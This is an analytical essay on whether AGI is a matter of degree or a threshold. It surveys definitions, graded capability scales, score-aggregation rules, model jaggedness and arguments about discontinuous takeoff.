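# Is AGI a Matter of Degree or a Threshold?

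## What AGI has meant, and four ways it could be a threshold

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the range of cognitive tasks that people can do. Definitions differ on how many of those tasks a system must do and how well. Researchers also disagree, more basically, about whether the term refers to a range of ability that systems have to different degrees or a threshold that a system either has or has not crossed.

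Both uses have had practical consequences. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), most of them at Google DeepMind, graded AI systems by level in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. They modeled their scale on the standard levels of driving automation and counted the chatbots of 2023 as a low grade of AGI. Under an agreement with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, Microsoft would lose commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, followed that clause from 2019 to its apparent end in April 2026 and pointed out the difficulty of telling when AGI had been reached. The companies needed a specific date to apply the clause, and grading systems by level would not have given them one.

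### Definitions from 1997 to 2018

Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about arms races. Gubrud meant "AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", able to reason with general knowledge and usable in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Such a system had to be able to replace a person at tasks like running a mine or planning a battle, but it did not have to be conscious. This definition sets a threshold at the human level, though Gubrud expected that real systems would probably develop through "varied and unexpected forms, bypassing human equivalence".

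Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with the same term without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, date this to 2001, while Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, remembered it as "2002 or so". Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI and thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial. Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", and the book was published under that title in 2007. Its definition required "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", as well as the ability to solve varied problems in varied contexts and to learn to solve new ones.

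The phrase "reasonable degree" sets no cut-off, and that seems to have been deliberate. Goertzel held that some systems are more general than others, but that no real intelligence will ever be totally general, since every system is better at some kinds of problem than others. Goertzel mainly wanted to distinguish AGI from narrow AI, such as a chess program that can do nothing else. Goertzel has not changed position since, and told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point" in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, in September 2026.

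OpenAI's Charter of April 2018 shifted the comparison from human minds to human work, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition sets a threshold, and the company's commitments treat AGI as a point that somebody will reach. OpenAI expects AI to have broad effects on society "before AGI". It also promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

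The Charter does not specify where the line is, though. "Most" could refer to jobs, hours or wages, and "humans" could mean the average worker or the best one. Morris and colleagues also object that a definition based on economic value seems to require companies to deploy a system before anyone can say whether it qualifies. Law or public opinion might prevent them from deploying a system that can already do the work.

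### "Transformative AI" and "powerful AI"

Some people dissatisfied with the term "AGI" have proposed replacements. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, wanted a term based on consequences, because a funder wants to know how many people a development will affect and how deeply. An AI system could have enormous effects without resembling a person. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. One of Karnofsky's examples is a system that speeds up science as a whole by reading the scientific literature, generating hypotheses and designing experiments, even though it lacks many ordinary human abilities.

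Karnofsky also gave a longer definition, which AI can satisfy in any of these ways:

- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that drives such a transition.
- It could do, unaided and at a cost similar to human wages, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages.
- It is itself the main driver of the transition, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

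Transformative AI is also a threshold, defined by its effects, but it is not obviously a sharper one. Karnofsky called even the longer version of the definition "far from precise". *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) finds the comparison with the industrial revolution imprecise too, because it is unclear what change on that scale would consist of. According to Muehlhauser in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, most people who encountered the short definition misunderstood it. Read strictly, the short definition also means that nobody could identify transformative AI until the transition was under way. Most of the longer version avoids this by focusing on what systems can do, but that brings back the problem of measuring ability.

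Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers "powerful AI" because he considers AGI "an imprecise term that has gathered a lot of sci-fi baggage and hype" (*Machines of Loving Grace*, quoted in *Comments on "Machines of Loving Grace" by Dario Amodei*). Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had also become less keen on the term by 2025, calling it "not a super-useful term", as Lockwood records in a collection of predictions about AI.

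Replacing the term "AGI" with "powerful AI" does not remove the threshold, because predicting when something will exist still requires a point at which it begins to exist. Lockwood also quotes Amodei as suspecting, in 2026, that powerful AI, enough to do most or all jobs, would exist in much less than five years.

### Four separate questions

People who argue about whether AGI is a threshold are often answering different questions. The four questions concern the ability itself, the word "AGI", the history of the technology, and its effects.

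One question is whether the underlying ability is graded, like fluency in French, or all-or-nothing, like whether a key opens a lock. Most writers on AGI treat machine ability as graded. In *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, a Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Amodei described models progressing from high-school to undergraduate level and then towards PhD level. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd treats both the number of tasks a system can do and how well it does them as continuous scales.

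Having two scales complicates matters. A pocket calculator is superhuman and narrow, while the first large language models were general and barely articulate, as Musser observes. Neither is simply "closer to AGI" until somebody decides how much each scale counts. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes this point formally. Take a system $A$ with a resource budget $B$ (computation, memory, time, tools), and let $\Pi(\tau, A; B)$ be its score on a task $\tau$. Its generality is then its average score over tasks drawn from some distribution $\mu$:

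$$G_\mu(A;B) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu}\,[\Pi(\tau, A; B)]$$

This score is a matter of degree, and it depends on the task mix $\mu$ and the budget $B$, so it can change even when the system does not. Majumdar gives a second measure, the highest score that the system reaches on all but a small fraction $\delta$ of tasks, and the two measures can differ widely. Suppose one system scores 0.8 on every task, and another scores 1 on 80% of tasks and 0 on the rest. Both average 0.8, but if $\delta$ is 10%, the first system gets 0.8 on Majumdar's second measure and the other gets 0. Either measure gives a threshold only if someone also chooses a passing score.

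"Human-level" does not by itself define that passing score. Majumdar argues that the phrase has no fixed reference group, because people differ in schooling, culture and access to tools. Researchers therefore have to choose a group, and their choices differ. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, while Morris and colleagues compare systems with adults who already have the relevant skill. A system could write contracts as well as the first group but much worse than the second. Majumdar concludes that claims of AGI are undefined rather than false until they specify tasks and resources. That standard is right for a theorem but demanding for a word, since "a good car" is undefined in the same way and people can still use the phrase when choosing what to buy.

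A separate question is whether the word "AGI" has a sharp boundary or a vague one. The classic example of a vague word is "heap." One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that is not a heap into one. Repeating that step leads to the absurd conclusion that ten thousand grains are not a heap either. Philosophers disagree about which step of this argument to reject. In practice, "heap" clearly applies to a large enough pile and not to a single grain, but for amounts in between, people who know the exact number of grains can still disagree about whether they make a heap.

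Amodei puts AGI in this class. In the same Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he compared it with "supercomputer", saying that computers kept getting faster and doing more and more useful things, but no discrete point separated supercomputers from earlier machines.

In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving offered a more forgiving comparison, with driving to the Bay Area. A driver in Chicago knows which way to go and knows that the car is not there yet. Near the end of the drive, the passengers can disagree about whether they have arrived, even with the same map in front of them, because the destination is vague. Likewise, talk about AGI can be meaningful from a distance even though the term is vague, but asking whether we have reached it becomes less useful as we get closer.

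Only some of the current argument fits that picture. Musser reports that OpenAI said AGI may have arrived or become imminent with the release of its Astra model in September 2026. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI came years earlier, with language models that could take on an open-ended set of requests. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, says today's machines still do not qualify, because a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet. Agüera y Arcas is judging machines by the breadth of what they can do, and Bach by how efficiently they learn. Because they use different criteria, settling the borderline cases would not resolve their disagreement.

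Another question is whether development jumps. Something measured on a smooth scale can still jump, as a household's internet speed does when fibre replaces an old telephone line, or it can change gradually, as a child's height does. For AI, it is useful to define a discontinuity as a jump in ability much larger than the change in computing power, data or research effort that produced it. Progress may therefore be fast without being discontinuous, for example if ability doubles in a year because spending rose enormously.

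People can grade ability by level and still expect sudden progress. Morris and colleagues say that progress between their levels may be nonlinear, and that a system may advance particularly quickly once it acquires the ability to learn new skills.

Finally, something important may begin at a particular point on a smooth scale. Heating water from 50 to 60 degrees Celsius mostly just makes it hotter, but at 100 degrees, at sea level, it boils. The threshold is in how the water behaves, not in the temperature scale. It also depends on the surroundings, since water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. An AI threshold could vary in the same way, with employers replacing workers at one level of ability where the systems are cheap and legal, and at a higher level where they are neither.

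Todd gives a version of this argument for AGI, saying that the cut-off on the two scales is arbitrary but the human level is a natural place to draw it. AI with a narrower range than people remains a tool that makes them more productive, but AI that could do almost everything a person can might act as an independent agent, more like an addition to the workforce, and the economy might then behave quite differently. Even if Todd is right, other effects could begin at different levels. Karnofsky's science-accelerating system would transform the world without being general, so an important threshold could lie well short of anything that should be called AGI.

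### How the answers combine

The everyday cases all have a graded scale underneath, and they agree on little else.

| Case | Underlying scale | Edge of the word | Does the change jump? | Does something begin at a set point? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sand becoming a "heap" | Graded | Vague | No | No |
| Water coming to the boil | Graded | Sharp | No | Yes, by physics |
| A teenager becoming a legal adult | Graded (maturity) | Sharp | No | Yes, by law |
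| A household getting "fast" internet | Graded | Vague | Yes | Not at any one speed |

So "intelligence comes in degrees" is a weak argument against an AGI threshold, because it addresses only the question about the scale and leaves the others open. But if general intelligence turned out to be all-or-nothing, like whether a key opens a lock, a system would have to acquire it at some moment, and the word "AGI" could also have a sharp boundary without anyone stipulating one.

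The teenager's case matters most for contracts and laws. Legislators chose the eighteenth birthday as an exact line, and real consequences such as the right to vote begin there, even though a person's judgement doesn't change overnight. A threshold of this sort needs a measurement that people can agree on and a reason to want a line, but it doesn't need a sudden change in the thing being measured. People can't move a boiling point by agreement, however, and they may not know where it is until they reach it.

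Several authors treat AGI as partly a matter of degree and partly a threshold, which a choice between the two would obscure. The historian Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, expects "a gradual, messy series of innovations and incremental improvements" to blur the difference between narrow AI and AGI, but also reports that many experts think machines past the threshold could start improving themselves at an accelerating pace. This combines smooth development and a vague boundary with a point at which something new begins. Morris and colleagues built a graded scale with agreed cut-offs, and still wrote that reaching one of its middle levels, "Competent AGI", may set off rapid social change.

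## Scales that measure AGI by degree

"Competent AGI" is one level on a scale that Morris and colleagues published in 2023 and revised in 2025. They grade systems by how well they do a task compared with people (performance) and by how wide a range of tasks they can do at that standard (generality). The scale has five levels of performance above "No AI" but only two categories of generality. A narrow system does a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

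| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example, as of 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
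| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this would be superintelligence) |

For English writing, for example, the percentiles refer only to people who are literate and fluent in English.

Some competing definitions of "AGI" correspond to different levels on the scale. Morris and colleagues place Shane Legg's definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, at Competent AGI. They place Agüera y Arcas's view, that the language models of 2023 were already AGI, at Emerging, and OpenAI's Charter definition at Exceptional. Two people can therefore agree that ChatGPT was at the Emerging level but disagree about whether that level should be called AGI.

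These placements take some interpretation. The Charter never mentions the 99th percentile, and it requires systems to be "highly autonomous", which Morris and colleagues treat as a separate choice about how people use a system. Some definitions don't fit on the scale because Morris and colleagues deliberately grade only what a system can do. For example, Joscha Bach's complaint that today's machines need to read the entire internet is about how they learn.

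To earn a general rating, a system must meet the standard on "most" cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues don't specify the tasks or the proportion. They mention a 90% rule as an example but don't adopt it. They say the right figure is probably very high but below 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. They also leave open whether some tasks, such as learning new skills, should be required. It is easier to show that a system falls short of a level than that it meets one, because a tester only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't.

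Forecasters need a question that somebody can eventually mark right or wrong, so they fix the proportion of work that AI must be able to do. According to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters, defines AGI as AI that surpasses top-10% experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The panel's median forecast for when this will happen is 2050.

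Each level of a graded scale has its own threshold. If the rule for Competent AGI were 90% of tasks, a system that improved from 89% to 91% would move up a level, though its users might not notice any difference. Morris and colleagues have replaced one disputed threshold with several, but this is still an improvement because less depends on any single threshold and people can say which one they mean.

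Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, want generality to be graded too. They call the scale of Morris and colleagues a valuable starting point, but argue that generality "manifests in degrees rather than as a binary property". They propose five levels above zero:

1. The system masters one task, as AlphaGo mastered Go.
2. It masters a set of closely related tasks, such as board games.
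3. It works across several domains that need different abilities, such as language and logic.
4. It works across the majority of human cognitive domains.
5. It can do everything that people can do cognitively.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale is more precise about breadth than Morris and colleagues' scale. It distinguishes a program that plays only Go from one that plays every board game, both of which Morris and colleagues would call narrow. But "majority" is as imprecise as "most", and the scale is less precise about performance because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel attach no percentile to "mastery".

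### Two scales from psychology

Two newer proposals use research on human cognition to decide which tasks count. Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

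Testers would give a system private tasks for each faculty, so that it couldn't have seen the answers in training. They would give a large sample of people the same tasks under the same conditions, including the same tools. Tools matter because a system that can search the internet isn't showing its memory when it answers a history question. The resulting profile would show the percentage of people that the system outperforms in each faculty, with no overall score. Burnell and colleagues illustrate the method with hypothetical systems, and say that good tests are still scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

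Burnell and colleagues still attach a demanding standard to their profile. They say that a system lagging behind people in even one faculty could not match the generality of human intelligence, and they describe a system above the human median in all ten as matching at least half of the sample. Most people would not be above the median in all ten, which is much harder than being as capable overall as the median person. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would manage it. Human abilities tend to go together, which raises the figure, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5 (with normally distributed scores), only about one person in eleven would.

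*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives an AI system a single score. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". Its ten domains of ability come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analyzing how people's scores on many mental tests correlate. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

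| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Most of the 30-point gain came from mathematics, reasoning and hearing. Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience, for example by applying a user's earlier corrections without a reminder. Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the score lists totals for only these two models, so it is a poor guide to the systems of late 2026.

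Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, so speed counts as much as reasoning. Someone interested in scientific research would probably weight the domains differently and get a different total from the same test results.

### Which humans?

The three research groups also differ in whom they compare AI with. Morris and colleagues use a different group of skilled adults for each task, so a Competent AGI has to match the median translator at translating and the median programmer at programming. No single person can do that across most skilled work. Burnell and colleagues would use one sample of secondary-school graduates for every test. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a "well-educated adult" rather than sampling real people. They include abilities that educated people often have, but exclude the combined expertise of all educated people. They call their target "human-level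 AI, not economy-level AI".

A system could therefore score 100 on the Hendrycks scale and still fall short of Competent AGI because it lacked the specialist skills of ordinary accountants and nurses. Conversely, a system with no long-term memory could never score above 90 on the Hendrycks scale, but it could conceivably match skilled adults on most tasks, depending on which tasks testers chose.

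Legg, a co-author of the DeepMind scales, has also proposed simpler tiers. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, "minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. Superintelligence goes beyond that. To test for minimal AGI, Legg would first have the system attempt a broad set of typical human tasks. If it passed, teams of people with full access to its details would spend months looking for weaknesses, and it would qualify if they found none.

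In that interview, from December 2025, Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it. By November 2026, Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* that the provisional estimate for minimal AGI before 2028 had risen to 65%. The LEAP panel's median is much later, at 2050, but some of the gap comes from the definitions. LEAP is forecasting a system that surpasses leading experts at nearly everything, at a limited cost, whereas Legg's only has to do what most people can do.

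### How to combine the scores

Combining scores from ten domains into a single score requires a formula, called an aggregation rule. Suppose system A scores 90 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth, and system B scores 81 in all ten. Both average 81, but whether they are equally close to AGI depends on whether strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another.

The generalized mean covers a whole family of answers. For $n$ domain scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, it is

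$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

At $p = 1$ the formula gives the ordinary average. Lower values of $p$ penalize weak domains more heavily. The result approaches the geometric mean (the $n$th root of the product of the $n$ scores) as $p$ approaches 0, equals the harmonic mean at $p = -1$, and approaches the lowest score as $p$ falls towards minus infinity.

| Rule | A: nine 90s and a 0 | A after raising its 0 to 10 | B: ten 81s |
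| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary average | 81 | 82 | 81 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 72 | 81 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 50 | 81 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 10 | 81 |

As the middle column shows, a modest improvement in one domain raises system A's average by only one point but its geometric mean from 0 to 72. The same progress toward AGI can therefore look gradual or sudden, depending on the formula.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) applies this family of means to the Hendrycks domain scores. Fourati argues that mental abilities depend on each other, as reasoning depends on working memory, so a severe weakness in one limits the rest. The proposed measure is the average of $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1. GPT-4 scores 7 and GPT-5 scores 24, compared with ordinary averages of 27 and 58 (the 58 is one point above the published total). When Fourati simulated raising only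 GPT-5's memory-storage score, from 0 to 30, the overall measure rose substantially.

The direction of this result is convincing, but the exact numbers aren't. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and GPT-5's geometric mean of 16 depends largely on the number chosen. Counting the zero as 1 point out of 100 would have raised the mean to about 39. Fourati also points out that 24 is close to GPT-5's results of roughly 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult test of abstract reasoning, but this is weak support because percentages on different tests aren't on the same scale.

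I don't think any value of $p$ is right for every purpose.

How much a missing ability matters to a company depends on the work it wants done. A system that can't hear can still produce written translations, but one that forgets its instructions every evening can't take over a whole job, however good it is at mathematics.

### Does a single scale exist?

All of these totals make sense only if a system can be placed on a single scale. The most obvious difficulty is that AI's abilities are jagged, far above people's on some tasks and below them on others. Willison (2025) quotes Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at work, as suggesting that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 could credibly count as "Jagged AGI". He meant that the models were superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but unreliable enough that it often took an expert to work out where to trust them.

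A model's ability can also be uneven within a single domain. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes models that answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to another that looks almost the same. A ten-domain profile would not show this, because both questions belong to the same domain.

A single score is a fair summary of models' abilities if the models that do best on one test also do best on the others. To check this, Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, calculated how much of the variation in models' scores a single underlying factor could account for. On four tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, that factor accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024. The share fell to 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when companies began to specialize models in step-by-step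 reasoning. The comparable figure for people is typically 40% to 60%.

This suggests that a single scale described the earlier models well but the later ones less well. However, four models are far too few to establish a trend, and Krakauer treats the result as provisional. The early figure is also inflated because newer models tended to be better at everything. None of the four tests measured long-term learning, on which GPT-5 scored zero.

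Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, makes the more basic objection that human intelligence isn't general either. He argues that it is highly specialized, and seems general only because people rarely think about the problems they can't solve. He gives the example of scrambling the fibres of the optic nerve. The signal would contain the same information, but the brain could not learn to see nearly as well, because it relies on neighbouring points in an image being related. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun said that human-level AI would arrive gradually rather than as a single event, because machines would need to acquire several abilities, such as learning how the world works from video, remembering and planning, and each would take time to develop.

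Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, offer a way to keep a single scale despite the first point. They start from the Legg-Hutter score, which defines intelligence as average performance over every task that a computer could in principle represent, with more weight on simpler tasks:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $V_\mu^\pi$ is how well the system $\pi$ does in the task environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes that environment. Nobody can calculate this score exactly, but it defines "more intelligent" in a way that doesn't depend on people. Genewein and colleagues add that anyone who finds this set of tasks too broad could limit it to those of current and future human interest. That could exclude tasks like seeing through a scrambled optic nerve, which people do poorly but hardly anyone needs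 them to do.

That answers LeCun's objection to the word "general", though someone still has to decide which tasks are of human interest. There is less to dispute about gradual progress. Genewein and colleagues say they don't need a precise threshold for AGI because the scale is continuous, and they use the term for roughly Competent AGI. They also think AGI is more likely to cause a series of changes than a single transformative step.

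*Stop Treating "AGI" as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) objects to making AGI the goal at all. It argues that the term creates an illusion of agreement among people who want different things, and that a vague goal makes for bad science because researchers can't test claims about progress towards it. The paper also argues that the goal disguises choices about what AI should be for, and who should benefit, as technical ones. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to pursue more specific goals, accept that there will be many of them, and involve more people in choosing them. A better scale would meet only part of this objection, since it could precisely measure progress towards a goal that people shouldn't pursue.

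The people who build the scales have mostly replied by publishing more detail. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose that developers report a jaggedness profile for each model. For each task $i$, they subtract the human average $\mu_i$ from the model's score $x_i$ and divide by the human standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

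The results are capped, for example at 3 in either direction, so that one vastly superhuman score doesn't dominate. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the capped results. A system that is above people by the same amount at everything, or below them by the same amount at everything, has an index of 0.

As an illustration, they calculated that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on a set of visual puzzles, which gave it an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 above average, which gave it an index of 0.91. The newer model was better at both and less jagged, though two tests can't show whether Gemini was becoming less jagged in general.

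Their paper keeps the levels of AGI but interprets them as a floor, the general level of ability above which a system's particular strengths rise. This is stricter than the 2023 requirement to meet a standard on "most" tasks, and closer to the lowest-score rule. Morris and colleagues also agree with critics that categories drawn from human psychology could lead researchers to overlook abilities that people don't have, and they suggest profiles of practical skills or economic effects as alternatives. They expect that very jagged systems could transform society long before their floor reaches AGI, so a rating based on the floor would come too late to warn of the change.

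## Arguments that AGI begins at a threshold

All of those scales treat general intelligence as building up gradually. Some people think it appears past a certain point instead, and they most often cite the difference between humans and chimpanzees as evidence.

### A jump in ability

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was making this comparison long before ChatGPT. With Nate Soares, he restated it in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their argument has four steps:

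1. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts. Human brains are three or four times larger and have some differences in wiring, but no extra module for engineering.
2. The brains of human ancestors got bigger and better in small steps.
3. People have nonetheless been to the moon, and chimpanzees can't begin to plan such a trip.
4. So adding more of the same ingredients can open up an enormous gap in ability, and this could happen with AI too.

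Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the last step with nuclear fission, in which a chain reaction grows or dies out depending on how many new neutrons each neutron produces on average. Starting from 1,000 neutrons, an average of 0.99 leaves practically none after a thousand generations, while an average of 1.01 leaves about 21 million. The physics is the same in both cases. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI could behave like this once AI systems can build better AI systems, which then build even better ones.

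This kind of threshold can lie on a smooth scale, as the boiling point of water does on the temperature scale. Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody knows where it is. People may have crossed it through language or abstract thought. For AI, the missing ability might be long-term memory, where GPT-5 scored zero on the Hendrycks scale.

The usual objection is that culture explains much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees, since a person who grew up without language or teachers would not get to the moon either. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about the physical world, but much better on social ones, such as learning a solution by watching somebody else. Vinding (2020), in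 *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, adds that the human leap came long after the two lineages split, which fits accumulated knowledge better than anatomy as an explanation.

If culture was the threshold, AI can't cross it as suddenly, because language models learn from humanity's writing from the start. For this reason, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that language and science may not be thresholds for AI. But in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) had already argued that culture can't be the full explanation, since chimpanzees who could pass skills directly to one another would probably still never understand linear algebra. He also suggested that people may be only slightly past the communication threshold. AI systems could copy entire skills between themselves, or run thousands of copies of their best scientist.

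That is a good reason not to assume that all the big thresholds are in the past, but it is weaker evidence that another one is near. Yudkowsky concedes that growth records can hardly confirm or refute claims about one-time gains.

A more damaging objection comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees mainly for technology, science or culture, so it could easily have left simple improvements in those abilities unused. When selection pressures changed, human ancestors could improve quickly. But AI companies are already trying hard to make their systems useful, and they tend to take easy improvements as soon as they find them. Christiano's explanation therefore accounts for the human leap without implying that AI will make a similar one.

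The similarity of the brains is also less informative than it looks. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* argues that the near-identical design of human brains is very little evidence of how hard it would be to engineer the step from a less able person's mind to a more able one's. Yudkowsky himself thought in 2013 that most of the difference between chimpanzees and people came from better algorithms rather than size. And AI models have already grown by far more than a factor of four. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4, four years later, was 1.8 trillion, which is about five quadruplings. The models improved greatly, but no single quadrupling produced anything like the gap between chimpanzees and people.

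OpenAI's 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment* says that the company used to expect AGI as a "discontinuous moment" when its systems would go from toy problems to world-changing ones, but now expects the first AGI to be one of a series of steadily more useful systems. OpenAI argues that if AGI comes as a jump, developers can only rehearse for it and treat present systems with exaggerated caution, as it says it did when it held back GPT-2 in 2019, but that if progress is continuous, they can release each system and learn from it how to make the next one safe. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, disputed the GPT-2 example, saying that the model's release in stages already followed this gradual approach.

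*A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, an essay in a MIRI series whose authors speak only for themselves, objects to OpenAI's use of the word "continuous". Forecasters usually use it to mean that progress stays on the trend suggested by past data, and such a trend can be extremely fast as well as predictable. OpenAI expects AGI's transformative effects to begin within a few years, and thinks the world after AGI will probably differ from today's more than today's differs from that of the 1500s. The essay's author finds it hard to reconcile these expectations with a gradual and manageable transition. This objection seems right, because learning from each release requires enough time between releases, which a smooth curve doesn't guarantee.

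In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind make a more careful version of the assumption, which they call "approximate continuity". They assume that general ability will not make large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually, but they allow for very rapid progress if AI itself speeds up the research.

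Google's own record so far mostly fits a pattern of steady progress. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its October safety report on the model of that name, found no significant overall acceleration of the company's AI research, although AI was automating parts of the work. The news site Decrypt reported that DeepMind's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, but DeepMind credited more computing power and organizational investment, and a rise explained by extra inputs is not a discontinuity. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), in The News International, reported that DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing abilities in November. In recursive self-improvement, AI helps to design, train and debug its successors. His statement and the safety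 report's finding could both be true if each advance is harder to find than the last, since help from AI may then be what keeps the index rising steadily. But this is one company's index, and steady progress so far can't rule out a threshold that nobody has reached.

Smooth progress can also look sudden to users. Suppose a task has ten steps, each step succeeds or fails independently, and one mistake ruins the task. If a system gets each step right with probability $p$, it completes the task with probability $p^{10}$.

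| Reliability per step | Tasks completed without help | Steps a person must fix in every ten tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 11% | 20 |
| 90% | 35% | 10 |
| 95% | 60% | 5 |
| 99% | 90% | 1 |

A small gain in reliability can determine whether a company can use a system unsupervised. Suppose a task has ten steps that must all succeed, and errors are independent. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the task about 60% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it about 90% of the time. A company that needs nine tasks in ten to come out right can stop checking every step only with the second system. The threshold depends on the job, because that same system would complete a hundred-step task only 37% of the time.

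A new skill can have a similar effect without making each attempt at a step more reliable. If a system that gets 80% of steps right learns to notice its failures and retry each failed step once, it will end up getting 96% of them right, and its success rate on the ten-step task will rise from 11% to 66%.

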